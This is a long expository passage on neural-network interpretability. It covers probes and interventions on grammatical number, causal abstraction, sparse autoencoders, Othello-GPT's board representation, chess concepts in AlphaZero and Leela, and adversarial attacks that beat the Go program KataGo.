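They then adjusted the activations slightly, just after the subject, so that the probe's output moved towards the right answer. In "An official estimate issued in 2003", the network had given "suggest" a slightly higher probability than "suggests", and after the adjustment it gave "suggests" a clearly higher one. Across the test set, accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4%. It also rose from 70.7% to 75.6% on grammatical nonsense sentences, where word meanings could not help.

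The adjustment used the right answer, so it is a test and not a way to improve the model. It fixed a third of the errors on the ordinary sentences. Those errors probably came from a wrong record of the subject's number. The rest may have had other causes, or the adjustment may have been too small to fix them.

### Comparing a network with an algorithm

These tests concern one feature at a time. Causal abstraction is a framework for asking whether a network carries out a whole algorithm. One candidate for agreement stores the subject's number and then chooses the verb that matches it. A rival stores the number of the nearest noun. The researcher replaces the stored number with the one from another sentence, "The key to the cabinets", and works out what each algorithm would do:

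| Stored number | Subject algorithm | Nearest-noun algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| From "The keys to the cabinet" itself | are | is |
| From "The key to the cabinets" | is | are |

The researcher then makes the corresponding swap in the network's activations. The share of swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer is its interchange intervention accuracy. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, state the requirement for a perfect match as

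τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here L is the network, H is the algorithm and i is a change to the network. The function ω gives the corresponding change to the algorithm, and τ translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables. Changing the network and then translating the result must give the same values as making the corresponding change to the algorithm.

Networks rarely keep each variable in its own set of units. Researchers therefore train an alignment map, a reversible function that rewrites the activations in new coordinates. They swap some of those coordinates and convert the result back. Most studies allow only linear maps, such as rotations. Geiger and colleagues describe a network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects are both matched or both mismatched. Psychologists had proposed an algorithm that compares the objects in each pair and then compares the two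 results. No groups of units corresponded to these steps, but the network's activations did after a rotation.

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that without the restriction to linear maps, any network matches any algorithm for the task it solves, under fairly weak assumptions. They assumed that every layer preserves all the information about the input and can produce every output, and that the network is large enough to hold the algorithm's steps. This works because each input leaves a distinct pattern of activations. An unrestricted map can assign each pattern the value the algorithm would have stored, and convert each swap of these values into activations that give the required output.

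The result also covers absurd algorithms. One such algorithm would record whether the sentence has an odd number of letters, and whether that answer is the same as the answer to "Is the subject plural?" Together, the two records determine whether the subject is plural, so the algorithm would always choose the right verb, and a network that solved the task would count as carrying it out.

They also tested networks that couldn't do the task. Pythia models of various sizes had to complete sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". Flexible maps matched an algorithm for this task perfectly even in models with random weights, while linear maps matched it almost perfectly only in a trained model. In the task with two pairs of objects, flexible maps reached over 80% on untrained networks, except for one of the three algorithms, where they stayed at around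 50%. Sutter and colleagues attribute this exception to the maps not being powerful enough.

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but deny that every match explains something. In their view, an explanation should predict what the network will do in cases the researcher did not use to find the match. A map fitted to sentences about keys should still work on sentences about children, and a map that only stores an answer for each training sentence would fail this test. Sutter and colleagues say that their own proof relies on extreme overfitting and gives no guarantee for unseen inputs. This turns a question about definitions into one that experiments can answer, though researchers do not always run them. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) criticises earlier studies of syntax for not sufficiently checking whether their learned interventions generalise.

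Researchers can also keep the linear restriction, on the grounds that later layers can easily read information in linear form. This rules out the absurd matches but may miss real representations that are non-linear. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences, for example, use a vector's direction to store a symbol's identity and its size to store the symbol's position. Geiger and colleagues knew of no such case in a large pretrained language model, while Sutter and colleagues consider the evidence for non-linear encoding strong. Comparing trained and untrained networks helps in either case, because a match that is equally good in both is not evidence of what training produced.

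### Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing

Probes and alignment maps find only what the researcher chose to look for, while a sparse autoencoder produces its own list of candidate features. It is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation vector as a sum of a few directions chosen from many thousands. Researchers look at the texts in which a direction is active and give it a name such as "plural noun". *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) applies this method to Pythia-70m and identifies features that influence the verb when researchers remove them from the subject or add them to it. One of these features responds to nouns for people and animals, so it probably would not respond to "keys".

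Circuit tracing tracks how one feature influences the next, for instance along the path from "keys" to "are". Anthropic's 2025 version replaces parts of the network with a more readable substitute, draws a graph of the features that contributed to one output, and checks the graph by suppressing features in the original network.

Both methods have known failures. In 2025, Heap and colleagues reported that autoencoder features from transformers with random weights scored about as well on automatic tests of interpretability as features from trained transformers. Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders on the same data from different random starting points, and in one large case the autoencoders shared only about 30% of their features. Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that ordinary linear probes recognised harmful requests of an unfamiliar kind better than autoencoder features did.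 Anthropic said that circuit tracing gave it satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts it tried. The original version of circuit tracing also did not explain how attention links formed, so it could show that information moved from "keys" to the verb but not why attention linked the verb to "keys" rather than "cabinet".

### Internal and behavioural evidence on syntax

The evidence that language models represent grammatical number is strong by the standards of this field. BERT passes the tests for information and use, and the LSTM passes the test for misrepresentation as well. Evidence on a wider range of grammar comes mostly from probes. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026) reviews 147 probing studies and finds higher accuracy for agreement and parts of speech than for hierarchical structure, negation or the roles that a verb assigns to its subject and objects.

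Behavioural tests suggest that language models don't always get even subject-verb agreement right. According to *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025), they do worse when there is an attractor (a noun between the subject and the verb that differs from the subject in number), which may mean that they use heuristics rather than a general rule. People find these sentences harder too. Behaviour alone cannot distinguish a heuristic from a correct procedure that sometimes fails to keep track of the subject. The LSTM experiment could, and it traced some of the errors to a wrong record of the subject's number.

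Davis, Bryant and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for targeted syntactic knowledge through grammatical error detection*, argued that a model which robustly encodes subject-verb agreement should also register agreement errors. They probed five models and found relevant information in those trained to fill in blanks, while next-token models did no better than a baseline. The results also varied with the probe's training data and the type of sentence. The poor result for next-token models is weak evidence against a representation of number, because a model can choose the right verb without marking a wrong verb in its input as an error. The variation between sentence types is stronger evidence against a general representation, which should work in all of them.

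Internal tests also depend on well-chosen sentences. The subject is the first noun in "The keys to the cabinet" and in sentences Hao and Linzen used, such as "The author that the teachers admire is happy". On such sentences, a pattern that meant "the first noun is plural" would pass the same probing, erasing and reversing tests as one that meant "the subject is plural". Sentences such as "Near the cabinet, the keys" would separate the two. Restricting the training data can also help. Millière and Buckner cite an experiment in which models trained only on sentences with the subject and verb side by side still applied agreement correctly when many words came between them.

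A negative result from an internal test is harder to interpret than a positive one. Hao and Linzen note that when their intervention has no effect, BERT may still be using a linear encoding that their method failed to find. Behavioural tests need no assumption about how a network stores information, and they can cover thousands of sentence types and models whose weights are secret. They measure how often a model gets the verb right, while interventions can show why it does so in the sentences tested. A researcher who has found the cause can predict which new sentences should make the model fail.

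## Does a network trained only on Othello moves learn the board?

Grammatical number is a single feature with two values, but in a board game researchers can look for a representation of the whole board. This is possible because a program can work out the true position after every move and compare it with the network's activations. Most of this research uses Othello, which has simple rules but far too many possible games for a network to memorise.

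### Why the moves don't show the position

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing discs on a board of eight rows (A to H) and eight columns (1 to 8). Each new disc must go on an empty square where it encloses an unbroken line of one or more of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs. The line can be horizontal, vertical or diagonal, and every enclosed disc changes to the player's colour. A player with no legal move misses a turn.

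The game starts with four discs in the centre. These diagrams show that part of the board during the first two moves:

```
      Start            Black plays C5      White plays C6
     3 4 5 6              3 4 5 6             3 4 5 6
 C   . . . .          C   . . B .         C   . . B W
 D   . B W .          D   . B B .         D   . B W .
 E   . W B .          E   . W B .         E   . W B .
 F   . . . .          F   . . . .         F   . . . .
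```

Black plays C5, enclosing the white disc on D5 and turning it black. White then plays C6, enclosing that disc diagonally and turning it white again. D5 has changed colour twice, although neither player moved there. If White had played C4 instead, D5 would have stayed black and D4 would have turned white.

The list of moves shows which squares are occupied, because discs never leave the board, but it doesn't directly show the discs' colours. A disc's colour depends on every later move that enclosed it, and whether a move enclosed it depends on the colours of other discs at the time. The obvious way to find the position is to update the board after each move, up to 60 times.

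### Legal moves in unfamiliar games

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, now known as Othello-GPT, to predict the next move. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square except the four in the centre. Nothing in the tokens indicates that C4 is next to B4, and the training data consist only of moves. The main version was trained on 20 million games in which a program chose legal moves at random. Strategy doesn't help predict such games, so the best prediction divides probability evenly among the legal moves.

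In new games, the network's most probable move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. No Othello move is always legal, because players can use each square only once, so the network could not rely on a single safe answer, as it could with "stay" in the corridor.

To test whether the network had memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another one without any game that began with C5, one of Black's four possible first moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games. The new network still chose an illegal move only 0.02% of the time in test games that it could not have seen. This rules out memorisation, but the network could still be using local rules, which could work equally well after any opening.

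Checking only the network's most probable move is a lenient test. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) added up the probability the network gave to all illegal moves. The total was low for most of the game but rose to 7.1% by move 58, so the network follows the rules less closely near the end than the 0.01% error rate suggests.

### Reading the board from the activations

Li and colleagues trained probes to classify every square as black, white or empty. The table shows each probe's error at the layer where it did best:

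| Probe | Untrained network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear | 25.4% | 1.7% |

On average, about 47% of the squares are occupied. Someone who knew which squares were occupied but guessed each colour by tossing a coin would therefore get about 23.5% of all squares wrong. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, recommends comparing probe scores with what simple facts about the input already predict. By this standard, the linear probe found very little information about the colours.

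The nonlinear probe recovered nearly the whole board from the trained network. On the untrained network it did no better than chance, so its accuracy evidently came mostly from what the network had learned in training.

A second version of the network learned from about 112,000 championship games. Its top move was illegal 5.17% of the time, and the nonlinear probe was wrong about at least 9.4% of squares. The two training sets differ in size and style of play, so the comparison doesn't show which difference made the board harder to read.

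### Changing one square

The probes show that the activations contain the board, but not that the network uses it. Suppose Black opens with C5, as in the middle diagram. White can now play C4, C6 or E6. To test whether the network uses its record of the board, a researcher changes the activations so that the probe reads D5 as white instead of black. On the altered board, White could play B5, C4, D3, E6 or F5. If the network uses the record, it should now give C6 almost no probability and give more to B5, D3 and F5. No real game reaches this position, because Black's first move always turns a white disc black, so the network can't have learned the answer from a game with this position.

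To make such edits, Li and colleagues repeatedly adjusted the activation vector x by

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

where L is the probe's loss if the altered board is taken as the right answer, and α sets the size of the step. This is how training works too, except that it changes the activations and leaves the weights alone. They edited the vector for the latest move, starting at the fourth layer and repeating the edit at every later layer. One edit was unlikely to be enough, because later layers also draw on the unedited vectors for earlier moves. In one example, the layer after the first edit changed the disc back to its original colour.

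Researchers tested 1,000 edits that led to reachable positions and 1,000 that led to unreachable ones. If the edited board had five legal moves, for example, they took the network's five most probable moves and counted the legal moves it had missed and the illegal ones it had included.

| Altered board | Average errors without the edit | Average errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable | 2.68 | 0.12 |
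| Unreachable | 2.59 | 0.06 |

Every illegal move on the network's list takes the place of a legal one, so errors come in pairs. An average of 0.12 errors therefore means at least 94% of the edits produced exactly the right set of moves, and an average of 0.06 means at least 97% did. A network that predicted the next move directly from past moves, with no record of the board, would not be expected to respond this way. The result for unreachable boards also shows that the network can combine the contents of squares in ways that never occurred in its training.

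### "Mine" and "yours"

Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board in an essentially nonlinear form. The interpretability researcher Chris Olah predicted instead that their probe was building on a simpler, linear representation. Nanda found one and described it in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*.

One neuron in the network responded to a white disc on D1 and a black disc on E2 when Black was about to move, and to the opposite colours when White was. In both cases, the disc on D1 belonged to the opponent and the disc on E2 to the player about to move. The network predicts moves for both players, and Black's legal moves become White's if every disc changes colour. It can therefore use one set of rules for both players if it records each disc as "mine" (belonging to the player about to move) or "yours" (belonging to the opponent).

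This explains why the linear probes failed. Let t be +1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. Let m be +1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc. The disc's colour, with black as +1 and white as −1, is then

c = t × m

If the network stores m along some direction, the same value of m means "black" on half the moves and "white" on the other half. A linear probe can't multiply t by m, but a nonlinear one can, and Nanda suspected that the original probe had learned to do so.

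In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes to classify squares as mine, yours or empty. At the best layer, these probes classified 99.6% of squares correctly, whereas linear probes for black, white and empty reached only 75%. Editing the network's representation of the board also became simpler. To turn one of the opponent's discs into the player's own, they added the probe's "mine" direction for that square to the activations at each layer. This left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the edit. They also found attention heads (separate parts of a layer's attention mechanism) that drew only on one player's moves, which is consistent with the network tracking ownership.

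The network represented the board, but in different terms from those the researchers had chosen. A researcher who had tried only linear probes for black and white would have concluded that it hardly represented the board. A failed probe is therefore evidence against one way of describing and storing a concept, but only weak evidence that the network lacks the concept. Researchers could keep trying new labels until one fit by chance, but here the new labels made a simpler probe work and led to successful edits, which a chance fit would be unlikely to do.

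### Replications and other games

Baldwin (2024) repeated the linear probes in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations* and also reported near-perfect edits. Hazineh and colleagues found linear board representations even in a transformer with one layer and one attention head, so the finding doesn't depend on the original network's size. Yuan and Søgaard experimented with several language models in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, and Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) cite those experiments in *MetaOthello* as evidence that the result holds across network designs and training methods.

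Chawla and colleagues then trained each network on a mixture of ordinary Othello and one of two variants. In one variant, only the two outermost discs of an enclosed line change colour. In the other, enclosed discs disappear, and a player may move to any empty square next to one of their own discs. Probes trained on either game could edit the network's record of the board in the other almost as well as that game's own probes could, so the network didn't keep a separate record for each set of rules.

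In another experiment, a network was trained on two versions of Othello that differed only in which token stood for which square. It learned the same arrangement of squares for both. The probe directions for the two versions had an average similarity of only 0.03, on a scale where 1 means identical, but rotating one set raised this to 0.98. The same procedure reached only 0.68 on shuffled directions.

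The linear probes use 192 directions, one for each combination of 64 squares and three contents. A list like this doesn't show whether "D5 is mine" and "E6 is mine" have anything in common. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, therefore built a probe on Smolensky's scheme for encoding structure in vectors. It learns one vector r for each square and one vector f for each possible content, and it converts the activations into a grid of numbers B. The score for content c on square s is

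score(s, c) = rₛᵀ B f_c

The probe uses the same vector for "mine" on every square. It was also about 99% accurate, although one version had only 57.5% as many parameters as the linear probes. Its vectors for the squares reflected the order of the board's rows and columns, even though the probe was not given that order.

Fodor and Pylyshyn demanded this kind of structure, in which the same parts can be arranged in different ways. Edits based on the new probe worked even when they changed several squares at once, but edits based on the ordinary linear probes worked about as well. Lee and colleagues also tried many strengths of edit for each position, which made success more likely. The edits therefore don't show that the network itself builds the board from separate squares and contents.

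Models trained on chess transcripts give similar results. Toshniwal and colleagues reported in 2021 that such models predicted legal moves accurately and appeared to track the board, but the researchers didn't look for the board in the models' activations. Chawla and colleagues list Adam Karvonen's 2024 study of chess-playing language models as one of the later studies that found state tracking. *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) reports that linear probes can recover which piece is on which square in chess models too, and that editing this information shifts move probabilities as expected.

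### A board computed by local rules

The edits show that Othello-GPT uses a record of the board but not how it works that record out. A group of researchers who examined its neurons in 2024 concluded that it probably relies on a bag of heuristics, although they couldn't rule out that it also had a single compact procedure. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, who extended this analysis, give an example. One neuron in an early layer follows this rule:

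```
IF    the last move was A4
AND   B4 is occupied
AND   C4 is occupied
THEN  mark B4, C4 and D4 as "yours"
```

D4 is a centre square and always occupied, so the column is full from A4 to D4. The player who took A4 has often just captured the discs on B4 and C4, in which case the rule is right. But the move may have captured discs along another line and left B4 or C4 unchanged. The rule then marks them wrongly, and later layers have to correct the mistake. The rule also applies only to these squares, so the network needs other neurons for the same pattern elsewhere.

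The later layers, which compute legal moves from the board, also contain local rules. Singh and colleagues tried to predict each neuron's activation from the answers to at most four yes-or-no questions about the position. In one layer, this accounted for more than 70% of the variation in 913 of 2,048 neurons. They then switched off the neurons that responded to a particular line of discs. A move's probability fell by 5.7 percentage points on average when that line made the move legal, compared with 3.1 points when a different line did. The neurons therefore help the network predict the moves their rules describe, but the network must have other ways of finding the same moves.

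One of these may be a shortcut for late positions. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the thirtieth move on, the correct legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board. As the board fills up, it becomes more likely that every empty square is legal, so a simpler rule may be enough. But edits to the board representation in the second half of the game still reduced the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the network was still using the board.

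A network that computes the board with a bag of heuristics still represents the board, because the information and use conditions don't restrict how the network produces the representation. In the corridor example, the heuristics went straight from recent moves to the next move and left no record of the cell. Othello-GPT's heuristics contribute to a record of the board that later layers use, and changing that record changes the predicted moves.

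Local rules also suit both the game and the network. Whether a move is legal depends only on the lines through its square, and the whole board allows only about a thousand different patterns of enclosed discs. A network with a detector for every pattern would have the complete legality rule as a list of cases. Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer would need about 60 layers to update the board move by move, and this one has eight. It has to do much of the work in parallel, so even a fully correct method might look like many small, separate checks.

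The heuristics are better evidence against a globally coherent model. Rules that each cover a few squares can conflict or fail to cover a rare position, while a general procedure would treat all positions alike. Othello networks also did not rely on the board when Vafa and colleagues trained them further on new tasks, which is another sign of incoherence.

The network may also record some squares less well than others. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) estimated that training contributed less to the network's representation of squares that don't affect which moves are legal next than to its representation of squares that do. Training still favoured recording the squares that don't affect the next move to some extent, partly because the network uses the same weights at every point in the game and so applies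 what it learned from points where such squares do matter.

All these experiments concern the current position and the next move, so Chawla and colleagues use "world model" to mean a representation from which one can reconstruct the current state, as distinct from a model that predicts how the state will change. Nothing in this research shows that Othello-GPT internally simulates future moves. Its training also did little to encourage this, because looking ahead doesn't help predict a random legal move, though it would help a network trained to win.

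## Do chess and Go networks learn the concepts that players use?

AlphaZero receives the position as input, whereas Othello-GPT has to work out where the pieces are. AlphaZero's task is to judge which side is more likely to win and find a good move. People do this with strategic concepts such as material (the combined value of a side's pieces) and king safety. AlphaZero's programmers left these concepts out and its training included no human games, so if its network contains them, they did not come from people.

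### Human concepts in AlphaZero

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, defined a concept as a function that turns a position into a number. They took many of these functions from Stockfish 8, an engine whose hand-written evaluation has separate scores for features such as material, king safety, threats and mobility (how freely the pieces can move). They wrote another 116 themselves, mostly for more specific features, such as forks, pins and pawn structure.

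They saved copies of the network throughout a training run of one million steps and showed each copy the same positions from human games. For every concept, layer and copy, they trained a separate linear probe. If z is the list of 16,384 activations at a layer, the probe's estimate of a numerical concept c is

ĉ = w·z + b

Training chose w and b to minimise

mean of (ĉ − c)² + λ(‖w‖₁ + |b|)

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the weights' sizes. This penalty pushes most weights to zero, so the probe has to rely on a small share of the activations. McGrath and colleagues then measured accuracy on new positions by r², which is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for one that always gives the average score. As controls, they trained probes on the network's input and probes for random numbers. Many concepts were easier to predict from the activations than from the input, so the network had done some of the work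 of computing them.

Probes for Stockfish's total score were very inaccurate early in training, began to improve after 16,000 steps, and reached an r² above 0.75 in the middle layers by 64,000 steps. Probe accuracy for many other concepts began to rise at around 32,000 steps. A second training run gave similar results.

To relate the concepts to AlphaZero's judgement, McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict the network's forecast of the result, v, directly from the concept scores:

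v ≈ tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b)

The tanh function keeps the result between −1 and 1. Material began to matter at about 16,000 training steps, and king safety, threats and mobility from about 32,000. Space, a measure of how much territory a side controls, began to matter late and had little effect. When the only inputs were the numbers of each type of piece, the weights settled after 128,000 steps close to the values that beginners learn, such as about five pawns for a rook.

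Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, came to similar conclusions from games between successive copies of the network, which he examined before he saw any of the other results. In his view, the copy from 16,000 training steps judged material only crudely, and the copy from 32,000 steps judged it soundly. The copy from 64,000 steps, he thought, was better mainly at judging king safety.

The probes did poorly on some concepts, many of them about pawns, such as the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a bishop. The penalty on weights may be partly responsible, because there are more pawns than any other type of piece and a probe may need many weights to cover them. A low score can also mean that the network has a different version of the concept. Among the positions where the probe's output differed most from Stockfish's total score, the probe's output was more favourable to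 White in 12, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can leave out such captures because its search plays them out first. AlphaZero's search doesn't extend itself to do this, so its network would benefit from taking them into account.

These results are only correlations, as McGrath and colleagues acknowledge. A pattern that predicts king safety could instead represent something that usually accompanies it, such as the number of enemy pieces nearby. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tested more directly whether AlphaZero's network uses such concepts. They took puzzles grouped by strategic theme and found a direction in the network's activations for each theme. Pushing the activations in that direction made the network better at the theme's puzzles, and the gain was largest for the directions that had best predicted the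 theme in new positions. This is evidence that the network uses at least some strategic concepts that people have named.

### Concepts that players may lack

The main aim of Schut and colleagues was to find concepts that people have not named. When AlphaZero searches, it prefers one line of play and rejects others. They assumed that some concept explains the preference, and that the network represents it as a direction v. They looked for the v with the smallest ‖v‖₁ that satisfies

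v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every move t

where z⁺ₜ is the list of activations after t moves of the preferred line and z⁻ₜ is the list after t moves of a rejected one. For something AlphaZero wants to avoid, they reversed the inequality. They used only positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move.

A direction found this way may apply to only one position. To filter these out, Schut and colleagues tried to teach each candidate concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves as the fully trained version in positions where the concept applied. They trained this student on some of those positions and tested it on others. Students improved much more than they did after the same training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

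They then tested the remaining candidates for novelty. They recorded the network's activations on 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games, and kept a candidate only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from the activations on AlphaZero's positions. This removed another 27.1%, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates. However, the test compares what happens in games, and players may know an idea that rarely appears in theirs.

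Four grandmasters took part in the final experiment: Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for the same puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it was AlphaZero's move. The paper gives percentages, which match the following numbers of puzzles:

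| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% (0 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 2 | 33% (4 of 12) | 58% (7 of 12) |
| 3 | 25% (3 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 4 | 38% (6 of 16) | 44% (7 of 16) |

Together they improved from 13 to 24 correct answers out of 52. If all the puzzles were independent and equally hard, a difference this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. But puzzles on the same concept are not independent, and Schut and colleagues note that difficulty may have varied. The fourth player improved by a single puzzle.

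A larger problem is that the study reports no control group. After seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's answers, a grandmaster might do better on any puzzle of this kind just by learning to expect quiet, unnatural-looking moves. Showing some players AlphaZero's lines for unrelated concepts would test this. The experiment with student networks did include such a comparison, so it is better evidence than the experiment with people that the concepts can be taught.

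It is also unclear how new the concepts are. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to g5, provokes a pawn into attacking it, and only then retreats to e3. The grandmaster moved the bishop straight to e3. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that players have long known how to provoke a pawn into weakening the enemy king's position, but they thought the purpose might be new, because the weakness allows a queen sacrifice several moves later. This looks more like an unusual combination of familiar concepts than a new one. The same grandmaster found none of AlphaZero's four moves for this concept before the lesson and two of four after it. For another concept, a player found AlphaZero's move before the lesson and missed one after it.

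The study makes it plausible that AlphaZero's unusual choices follow patterns that experts can learn. Its results from four players show that a world-class player can sometimes learn such a pattern, but not how often this happens or whether the lesson on a particular concept caused the improvement.

### Plans and reflexes

A network that plays chess well doesn't necessarily look ahead. In a knight fork, for example, a knight attacks two pieces at once and usually wins one of them. A network could recognise this pattern on the current board and play the fork by reflex, because such moves usually worked in training. A network that plans would represent the capture that comes next and play the fork because of it. Both would choose the same move in most positions, but only the planning network would detect that the fork fails when the attacked queen can reply with checkmate.

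*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) gives three conditions for planning. An agent must form possible sequences of future actions, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and be influenced by them when it acts. A probe that predicts an agent's later moves is therefore not enough to show that the agent plans, because an agent acting out of habit can also be predictable.

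In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that follows AlphaZero's design. They removed its search and examined only the network that proposes moves, a transformer with one vector for each square. In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn has to capture it, and a white rook then moves to h4 and gives checkmate. The knight never touches h4, but if the network looks ahead, the vector for h4 should still affect whether it moves the knight.

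To test this, Jenner and colleagues ran Leela on a slightly changed board and copied the activations into its run on the original board, one square at a time. They chose changes that altered Leela's move but hardly affected a weaker network, so that the changes would disturb more than simple patterns. They did this for about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and the weaker network didn't. At the tenth layer, replacing the activations for the square where the third move lands (h4 in the example) reduced the right move's log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to lower its probability from 50% to 13%. The most influential other square, excluding the changed square and the one where the first move lands, reduced the log odds by 0.55 on average, enough to lower the probability from 50% to 37%.

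They also found an attention head that often carries information from the third move's square to the first move's. In over 10% of puzzles, setting this one connection to zero, out of about 1.5 million attention values in the network, was enough to lower the right move's probability from 50% to 18% or less. A probe predicted where the third move would land with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% in a network with random weights.

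The interventions go well beyond predicting later moves with a probe, because they show that information about a future move affects the present one. But they fall short of all three conditions. Jenner and colleagues followed only the best line in each puzzle and didn't test whether Leela compares it with others. Leela might also recognise a whole mating pattern, including the square where it ends, through a sophisticated reflex. The puzzles were unusually complicated, so the results don't show how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary positions. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the analysis and reported that Leela can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines. How it does so depends heavily on the position.

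The evidence for planning is more complete in Sokoban, a puzzle in which an agent pushes boxes onto targets. The agent can't pull boxes, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Bush and colleagues examined an agent that had learned by trial and reward, with no built-in model of the game. They trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Probes given only the activations for that square did far better than probes given the board.

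The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues watched these routes develop as the agent computed. In one case, the arrows first traced a short route that was blocked, then switched to a longer one that worked. The agent extended routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and worked on several at once. By altering the routes in the activations, Bush and colleagues could steer the agent into following different ones. The routes also emerged in training at about the same time as the agent's ability to solve more puzzles when given extra time to compute, which would not help an agent that acted purely by reflex. The evidence that the agent evaluates routes comes mostly from individual examples, but together with the interventions it makes planning the best explanation.

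A network can also look ahead and find the winning move but not play it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, passed the activations from each of Leela's layers to the part of the network that chooses a move, to see what it would have played if it had stopped at that layer. In 8,648 puzzles, an earlier layer gave the right move but the final output didn't. Most of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and Leela usually played a quiet move instead. These puzzles also showed the signs of look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues had found.

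Sandmann and colleagues suspected that a preference for safe play was overriding the solution. They calculated a change to the activations that would reduce Leela's tendency to limit the opponent's threats, and applied it near the end of the network. Leela then solved 71.7% of the puzzles. On a broader set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change gained 519 solutions and lost 129, so the preference is sometimes useful. But in the positions Leela gets wrong, its training targets would favor the right move. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that produces those targets, the right move received 93.1% of the target's weight on average. Leela had probably learned a rule that suits ordinary games and applied it where it doesn't fit.

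Leela therefore uses something like planning as well as something like reflex, and either can determine its move. To someone who saw only its moves, its mistakes in these puzzles would suggest that it can't look ahead.

### How a weak opponent beats KataGo

KataGo, an open-source Go program that learns by self-play much as AlphaZero did, plays far better than any person. In Go, stones of one colour that are next to each other along the lines of the board form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and a player who fills the last liberty captures the whole group. In this simplified position, KataGo has the X stones:

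```
 . O O O O O O O .
 O X X X X X X X O
 O X O O O O O X O
 O X O . O . O X O
 O X O O O O O X O
 O X X X X X X X O
 . O O O O O O . .
```

The ring of X stones has one liberty left, on the bottom row, second from the right. If O plays there, O captures all 20 stones. KataGo can't save them by capturing the O stones inside, because it would have to fill both of their empty points at once.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The program plays Go badly in general, but it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It lets KataGo surround a small group of stones, then surrounds the ring of KataGo's stones. KataGo treats the ring as safe and doesn't defend it until too late. The attack could succeed even when KataGo's search made 10 million visits to positions before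 each move. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the method and used it without a computer to beat several superhuman programs, so the weakness isn't limited to one network.

KataGo's developer, David Wu, suggested as an explanation that the network may count a group's liberties by passing information from stone to stone. This works for a line of stones, but in a ring the information can travel all the way round, so the network may count the same liberty more than once and overestimate the total. This would fit KataGo's design, in which each layer mostly combines information from neighbouring points.

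*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* tested whether that design is the whole cause by training a Go program with a transformer, which can connect distant points directly, in place of KataGo's usual network. A newly trained attacker could still beat it with rings. The design therefore can't be the only cause, but the explanation could still hold if transformers also learn to count from stone to stone.

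KataGo's developer had meanwhile begun adding positions from the attack to its training in December 2022. This protected KataGo against the original attacker but not against new ones. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a retrained attacker won 65% of games against the version of December 2023, when KataGo made 4,096 visits per move. The developer added positions from the newer attacks in February 2024. Another attacker won 56% of games against the version of May 2024, even at 65,536 visits. Its rings were larger and more oblong than the original ones. The lower win rates suggest that the extra training helped, but it didn't remove the weakness.

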